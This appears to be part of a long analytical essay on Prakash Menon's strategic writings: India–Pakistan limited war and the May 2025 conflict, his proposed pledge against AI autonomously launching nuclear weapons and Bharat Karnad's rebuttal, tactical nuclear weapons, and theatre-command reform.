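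Kulkarni, then a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University, accepted most of Menon's warning about escalation. She wanted more discussion of weaknesses in Indian intelligence and of Pakistan's "full spectrum deterrence", its policy of having nuclear options for every level of conflict. She also warned that Menon's demand that India rethink the use of force should not lead readers to conclude that force is futile.

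She wrote just after a crisis that closely followed the book's pattern. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed about forty Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated from the air the next day. On 26 February, the day of the Indian strike, Jacob (2019) published an interview in which Menon said that low-scale strikes had little political value for changing Pakistan's behaviour.

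### The case for limited strikes

G. D. Bakshi, a retired major general, wrote a doctoral thesis on the same subject at the same university and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Limited War Under Conditions Of Nuclear Symmetry*, Bakshi (2009) called for an Indian doctrine for fighting such wars. He later wrote a book for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi. Defence and Security Alert (2012) reported that he wanted India to rely more on air and naval power than on land attacks, and to deter Pakistan by punishing it.

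His case for limited strikes has become stronger since, because India now has better weapons for them. An event notice from the Harvard Kennedy School describes how India's search for ways to punish Pakistan began with plans for ground invasion and ended with precision weapons fired from a distance. India can now destroy a militant camp without sending tanks across the border. Pakistan would have little reason to answer with a nuclear weapon, since that would invite its own destruction. Supporters of limited strikes can also aim for less than Menon demands of them. India only has to make Pakistan's generals lose something after each terrorist attack, not change their minds, and they have no reason to stop if India never hits back.

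Menon responds that strikes should be judged by how Pakistan behaves afterwards, whatever they destroy. By that standard, as Kulkarni pointed out, neither the commando raids of 2016 nor the Balakot strike succeeded, because Pakistan did not stop supporting militants. This is a strong argument against the claim that strikes will end terrorism, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that they prevent some attacks. A strike could prevent attacks without ending terrorism, and nobody can count the attacks that did not happen.

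Menon himself may have moved a little toward Bakshi's view. The headline of one of his later columns, about drone attacks, begins "India must strike to deter", which sounds more like Bakshi than like the book, though editors usually write the headlines.

### The four-day conflict of May 2025

The May 2025 conflict is the biggest test of the argument so far. Menon's book came out seven years earlier, so any conclusion drawn from it about the conflict is an inference, not his own verdict.

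On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. It suspended trade and revoked the visas of Pakistanis in the country, according to its government's Press Information Bureau. In the early hours of 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, in an operation that lasted 25 minutes, according to Chatham House. Pakistan hit back, and by the ceasefire on 10 May each country was attacking the other's military bases. Open Magazine's *Pahalgam in Memory* lists among India's targets the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, the city where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Pervaiz noted in *One Year After Pahalgam* that neither country had made such deep strikes across the international border since they openly became nuclear powers.

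The political aim was about as vague as Menon would have feared. Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, later said that Narendra Modi gave the armed forces their instructions at a meeting on 29 April. According to The New Indian Express' *'Big lesson for Pakistan'* (2026), Modi told them to act in their own time, leave no reason for failure and have evidence. Chauhan told Deshpande (2026), in *The political resolve was to do something big*, that the government wanted to "teach Pakistan a lesson". In The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, Sushant Singh found gaps in Chauhan's version of the conflict, but Chauhan had no obvious reason to make his instructions sound vaguer than they were. The instructions gave the forces political direction but did not explain how India would know that Pakistan had learned the lesson.

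India used many of the methods Menon had recommended. It relied on firepower, took no territory and tried to explain itself quickly. Rajiv Ghai, the Director General of Military Operations, called his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May. The Caravan's *Vermillion Lines* (2025) quotes Ghai as saying the reply was that a severe response was "inevitable and in the offing". The call supports Menon's view that a limited war is hard to control, but it also shows a weakness in his remedy, because India's plan to de-escalate works only if Pakistan goes along with it.

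RUSI's *Calibrated Force* attributes the loss of Indian aircraft on the first day to rules of engagement that kept the operation limited. Menon described a very similar conflict between political limits and military needs. Within four days the targets had widened from militant camps to air bases.

The outcome counts against Menon's position, because there was more room for conventional force than it had suggested. Indian weapons hit major Pakistani bases, Pakistan did not use a nuclear weapon, and the fighting stopped. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, expects nuclear weapons to keep inducing restraint and thinks an all-out war over territory unlikely, but he does not rule out more terrorist attacks followed by retaliation and escalation. RUSI credits India's discipline with possibly preventing a wider war, while Akhtar, in *Strategic Reckoning*, credits Pakistan's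 restraint.

It is hard to know how close the two countries came to nuclear war. An unnamed American diplomat told The Caravan that the world had not been so near a nuclear exchange since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because the United States was claiming credit for the ceasefire, while Indian and Pakistani officials had a reason to play it down. Brookings advised caution about both governments' claims that they had managed the risks carefully. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) noted that the two governments gave different accounts of how the ceasefire came about. If India and Pakistan needed American help to stop fighting, supporters of limited strikes cannot count on the two countries stopping the next round without it.

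Menon could reply that this was not a limited war. In his 2019 article he wrote that limited war under the nuclear shadow "remains untested", and he put Kargil, punitive strikes and border skirmishes in other categories. But it is hard to see what, short of the disaster he predicts, would count as a test if four days of Indian and Pakistani attacks on each other's military bases do not.

Menon's case looks stronger on the political result. Rana (2026), in *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'*, reported that Chauhan still regarded Pakistan's proxy war as a major concern sixteen months later. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026), Pakistan was apparently willing to risk another such operation. These are judgments about Pakistan's intentions, and a careful count of attacks before and after would be better evidence. Bisaria, in *New doctrines,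 old dangers*, takes the more favourable view that India now has a credible doctrine of controlled escalation, though even he calls the truce fragile. India's response has also grown each time, from commando raids in 2016 to air strikes in 2019 and attacks on air bases in 2025. This helps Menon's case, because India would not have needed the later strikes if the earlier ones had deterred Pakistan for long.

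India has since committed itself more firmly to retaliation. *India's New Counter-terror Doctrine* (Raja Mohan, 2025) reports Modi's declaration that the threat of nuclear escalation would no longer deter India, and Chauhan has said that India now treats terrorist attacks as acts of war. India's reaction to another major attack, which Menon called "impossible to guess" in 2018, is now fairly predictable. That may make Pakistan's army more careful, but it also means that a militant group could start a war between two nuclear powers even if the army had not ordered the attack. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that Pakistan's military has promised to retaliate in kind. General Panag, a commentator quoted in The Wire, expects the next round of fighting within five years, with both sides better armed.

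## Newspaper columns on nuclear weapons, AI and defence reform

Menon writes a weekly column for ThePrint, according to the Toda Peace Institute, and Asia Centre Bangalore republishes many of his articles. He often returns to two convictions from *The Strategy Trap*: nuclear weapons are useless for fighting wars, and elected leaders should decide the purpose of force before generals decide how to use it. The column format leaves him little room to argue, and in both of the 2023 columns that annoyed Bharat Karnad, he introduces his new proposal near the end and gives it only a few sentences.

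### The pledge on AI

*India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons* appeared in ThePrint on 16 May 2023, twenty-five years after India's nuclear tests. Most of it is about surviving an attack. Because India has promised not to strike first, its weapons and leaders must be able to survive a nuclear strike and respond. Menon thought an enemy might start with a cyber attack to cut the links between leaders and weapons, and then target the leaders.

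Most of his remedies were physical. Planners normally assume that a country needs two groups of leaders in separate places so that one survives. Menon wanted India to consider three, ideally two underground and one in an aircraft. He ranked missile submarines first among India's nuclear forces, land-based missiles second and aircraft last. He also wanted stronger cyber defences for the command network, where he apparently expected AI and quantum computing to "play a major role".

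Menon wrote that India should declare that its AI "will not be used for autonomously launching nuclear weapons". He added that the United States had already made such an announcement and that the two countries could cooperate on the matter. He ended by warning against letting the promises of machines overwhelm human wisdom.

Menon never said why India needed the pledge, but the rest of the column gives a reason. A machine's main advantage is speed, which matters most to a country that fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack, and Menon dismissed that fear. He thought such an attack would be militarily difficult, and that its smoke and fallout could ruin the climate of the subcontinent and even of China. If India's submarines and some of its leaders can survive a first strike, people have time to decide on the reply. Relying on people would be harder if an attack killed everyone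 with the authority to order retaliation, but a third group of leaders would make that less likely.

The pledge requires only that a person decide to fire, so AI could still analyse satellite images, warn of an attack or recommend a target. Menon probably had in mind the American commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which was wider. It kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

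That difference matters because Menon fears an accidental war in which leaders misread an enemy's movements and fire first. An AI system that wrongly reported an attack could mislead them in the same way. If they then ordered a launch, India would have started a nuclear war without breaking Menon's pledge.

### Karnad's reply

In *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, Karnad called the column a "senseless and grating piece of dross". He thought AI was too new for anyone to give up, since even the United States and China did not yet know what it could do for their armed forces. He accused Menon of "giving up leverage before acquiring it", which he considered an old Indian habit. Jawaharlal Nehru had campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the resulting 1963 treaty left India with only underground tests, which were more expensive. Atal Bihari Vajpayee had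 stopped testing in 1998, although by Karnad's account officials had warned that the hydrogen bomb design had failed. Karnad also thought Menon exaggerated India's influence if he expected other countries to follow its example.

Menon saw a role for AI in nuclear command, but Karnad took him to be saying that AI should have "no part in India's nuclear deterrence systems and posture", so Karnad was mostly answering a different proposal. Uncertainty about a technology is a good reason to keep options open, but Menon's pledge would close only one, and India could still find out what AI can do for early warning or communications. Menon also did not claim that India would inspire the world, since he wrote that the United States had gone first.

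Karnad's point about leverage is better, and he could have used it against the narrow pledge. A year earlier, in ThePrint's *India's nuclear doctrine is useless* (2022), he had called for India to threaten first use against China and to keep missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack. Such a force gives leaders only minutes to decide, so its commanders would have an obvious reason to want automation. Karnad could also have asked why India should make the pledge unilaterally when it might trade it for matching pledges from China and Pakistan.

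Even so, autonomous launch would make a poor bargaining chip. India would have to build the system, or at least look ready to, and accept the risk of a false alarm while diplomats negotiated. A country that intends to strike second has little use for such a system. The pledge has a different weakness, which neither man discussed. Other governments would struggle to verify it, because nobody can tell by looking at a missile what software is allowed to fire it. The pledge might do more to restrain India's own weapons designers than to reassure Pakistan.

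A reader commenting on Karnad's post complained that Menon's only reason for the pledge was that the United States had made one. The complaint is unfair to the column as a whole but nearly true of its three sentences about AI, which would have benefited from another paragraph.

### India's position since 2025

India has since stated the principle Menon wanted, but it abstained when the United Nations General Assembly voted on a similar one, as Ballawar (2026) describes in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*. Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, asks states to keep human oversight central to nuclear decisions and to publish national policies on it. It also covers risks that Menon's pledge leaves out, including automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

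Less than three months later, on 24 February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This rules out autonomous launch about as clearly as Menon's wording does. However, it is a diplomat's statement rather than an amendment to the 2003 doctrine, and it does not specify how far those humans may rely on a machine's advice.

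Ballawar, formerly associated with India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because of how the resolution came about, not its aim. On this view, India wants rules negotiated by consensus among all states, including nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India. That fits India's long record on disarmament, but Ballawar quotes no official explanation of the vote. India may also have disliked the request to publish a policy on how its nuclear command works.

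There is no evidence that Menon's column influenced Misri's statement. By 2026 the idea had much more powerful supporters, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement also weakens Karnad's case, because the two countries he described as leading in AI had endorsed the principle.

*A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from Menon's own Takshashila Institution, goes further than he did and recommends keeping lethal autonomous weapons out of every country's nuclear force. This would rule out a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own target after a person launched it, which Menon's pledge would still allow. The paper is not evidence of Menon's own view.

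### Tactical nuclear weapons and "punitive" retaliation

Six weeks before the AI column, on 4 April 2023, Menon had also argued against adding tactical nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. He was responding to Vladimir Putin's announcement in March that Russia would station such weapons in Belarus. The Takshashila Institution lists the column as *Should India make tactical nukes to counter China?* Menon's answer was "a clear no", as long as India keeps its promise of no first use.

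Supporters of tactical nuclear weapons hope that an army losing a conventional war could use a few of them to recover without causing an all-out nuclear exchange. Menon granted that this had "some theoretical merit", but objected that the other side would also choose what happens next, and would do so amid fear, distrust and uncertainty. He did not believe two governments could communicate carefully by using small nuclear weapons against each other.

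He also doubted that China would fight the kind of war in which India might want such weapons. In that war, China would be trying to seize a large area across the Himalayas, despite difficult terrain and a capable Indian defence, using forces it might need against Taiwan. Menon found in *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and Accidental War* that Chinese and Indian nuclear doctrines share beliefs that India and Pakistan do not, which helps explain why he is calmer about China. But he would keep no first use even if Beijing dropped its own pledge, unless India came to believe that nuclear weapons had a military role.

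In the column, Menon suggested replacing "massive" retaliation with "punitive" retaliation, a term he took from the strategist K. Subrahmanyam. This would let India choose the size of its reply, even to a single small weapon. Menon called the change semantic, but India would gain this flexibility only if somebody also planned the smaller strikes.

Karnad argued that a punitive strategy is credible only with a large stock of tactical weapons, of 2, 5 and 10 kilotons, so Menon's proposal undercut his own case against such weapons. This is the strongest point in Karnad's post, because if Pakistan's weapon is very small and India's smallest is much larger, India cannot reply without escalating. Karnad first called Menon a believer in massive retaliation, but several paragraphs later acknowledged that Menon wanted to replace it.

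Karnad's conclusion does not strictly follow, because India could vary the number of weapons and their targets as well as their explosive power. Using one existing warhead against a military base would be far less than a massive strike. But Pakistan would have to recognise that as restraint, and Menon gives little reason to expect it to. The same problem is worse for Karnad, because a tactical arsenal is useful only if both sides can exchange nuclear strikes and then stop. Abhishek Saxena, then at the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, had challenged him on this in *India's nuclear doctrine not useless. Stay with no-first-use* (ThePrint, 2022), arguing that nobody can reliably separate a limited nuclear attack from a full-scale nuclear war. Saxena also cited Indian troops' occupation of heights in the Kailash Range in August 2020 as evidence that India could respond to China without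 nuclear threats.

Karnad concluded from remarks by Shivshankar Menon, the former National Security Adviser, that India had already adopted punitive retaliation in practice by 2011–2014, when Prakash Menon was Military Adviser. He reasoned that nobody had told Prakash Menon, who was still recommending the change in 2023. He took this as confirmation that Military Advisers have never had a part in nuclear decisions. As far as he knew, no Military Adviser had been allowed near Trombay, the site of India's main nuclear research centre.

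This is one critic's assertion, and his evidence is weak. Menon was asking for a change to the published doctrine, which commits India to massive retaliation whatever planners may have agreed in private. If he had known of a secret change, he could hardly have revealed it in a newspaper. Karnad's claim that there was a secret change rests on his interpretation of another man's remarks. Menon was also not a complete outsider to the nuclear establishment, since the Department of Atomic Energy had funded some of his earlier research.

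Karnad may still be right about the post. In *India's Theatre Command System*, Menon (2020) wrote that the Chief of Defence Staff advises the political leadership in the nuclear chain of command, and he did not mention the Military Adviser. But India had no Chief of Defence Staff during Menon's own term, so this is little evidence of what he did then.

### Defence reform

Menon's 2020 paper for Takshashila is mainly a plan for theatre commands. India's army, navy and air force mostly run their own commands, and the government had just given the new Chief of Defence Staff the task of bringing them together. Menon proposed a Northern command to face China, a Western command to face Pakistan, and two maritime commands, headquartered in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, to divide the Indian Ocean between them. He wanted each theatre to be as large as one commander could manage, so that forces could move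 easily within it.

The three service chiefs would lose control of operations and concentrate on training, equipment and personnel. Together with the four theatre commanders, they would make military strategy in a committee under the Chief of Defence Staff. Menon wanted the first Western commander to come from the air force, because he saw terrorism as the main threat from Pakistan and wanted India to be able to strike quickly from a distance. He also thought China was the greater danger and that too much of the army faced Pakistan.

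In a paper dated 12 June 2020, Menon proposed placing the army corps in Ladakh, which faces both China and Pakistan, under the Western command because of the terrain. On 15 June, Chinese and Indian troops fought in Ladakh's Galwan Valley, and twenty Indian soldiers died. Under Menon's plan, the commander responsible for Pakistan would have had to handle the most serious clash with China in decades.

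Menon also worried about who would do the thinking in the new Department of Military Affairs. The government had told the department to find staff from existing personnel, so officers on the joint military staff were doing second jobs there. He addressed the shortage in a 2020 article, "Human Capital for the Department of Military Affairs". In the theatre paper, he accepted double jobs only as a temporary measure, because the department should decide what the forces are to achieve and the joint staff should work out how. That division is sensible, although his plan keeps the Chief of Defence Staff in charge of both. Menon saw the chief as a bridge between the two, but the chief would also be judging his own work.

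Menon thought the lack of a written national security strategy made the problem worse, because the defence minister had no agreed basis for directing the forces. His June 2020 article on self-reliance applied the same reasoning to weapons production. Production has grown a great deal since then, but that growth does not settle his question of which weapons India needs. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *A Halting Turn* that defence exports rose from roughly $60 million to $4 billion over twelve years, but also notes concern that some firms put Indian labels on foreign equipment.

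The air force has been the main source of doubt about theatre commands. It has few aircraft for two long borders and can move them between fronts quickly, so it worries about tying them to one commander. *Theatre Command for India* (2026), from the air power think tank CAPSS, points to the risk of fragmentation. In The Week's *Why IAF doesn't want India to rush theaterisation?* (2026), the air force chief, A.P. Singh, denied opposing the reform but asked for gradual steps and a design based on India's needs instead of foreign models.

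Menon was impatient with the air force's resistance to joint commands, which he called "simply the modern way of fighting wars". He described one of its arguments, that India has too few resources and no expeditionary missions, as "misleading". But he made a concession under which theatre commanders would fully control only some of their forces, and the joint staff in Delhi would decide where the rest went. This would meet much of the air force's concern, depending on how many squadrons fell into each group, but Menon gave no numbers.

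Menon was too optimistic about the politics of theatre commands. In 2020 he wrote that the political leadership had left the service chiefs "no choice". Six years later, Mukherjee found that the government had left the matter largely to the military, which led to "institutional in-fighting". According to Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026), the defence secretary said in October 2026 that a blueprint was ready, but the Cabinet Committee on Security had yet to approve it. Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026) reported that the Chief of Defence Staff, N.S. Raja Subramani, was still arguing for the commands in November.
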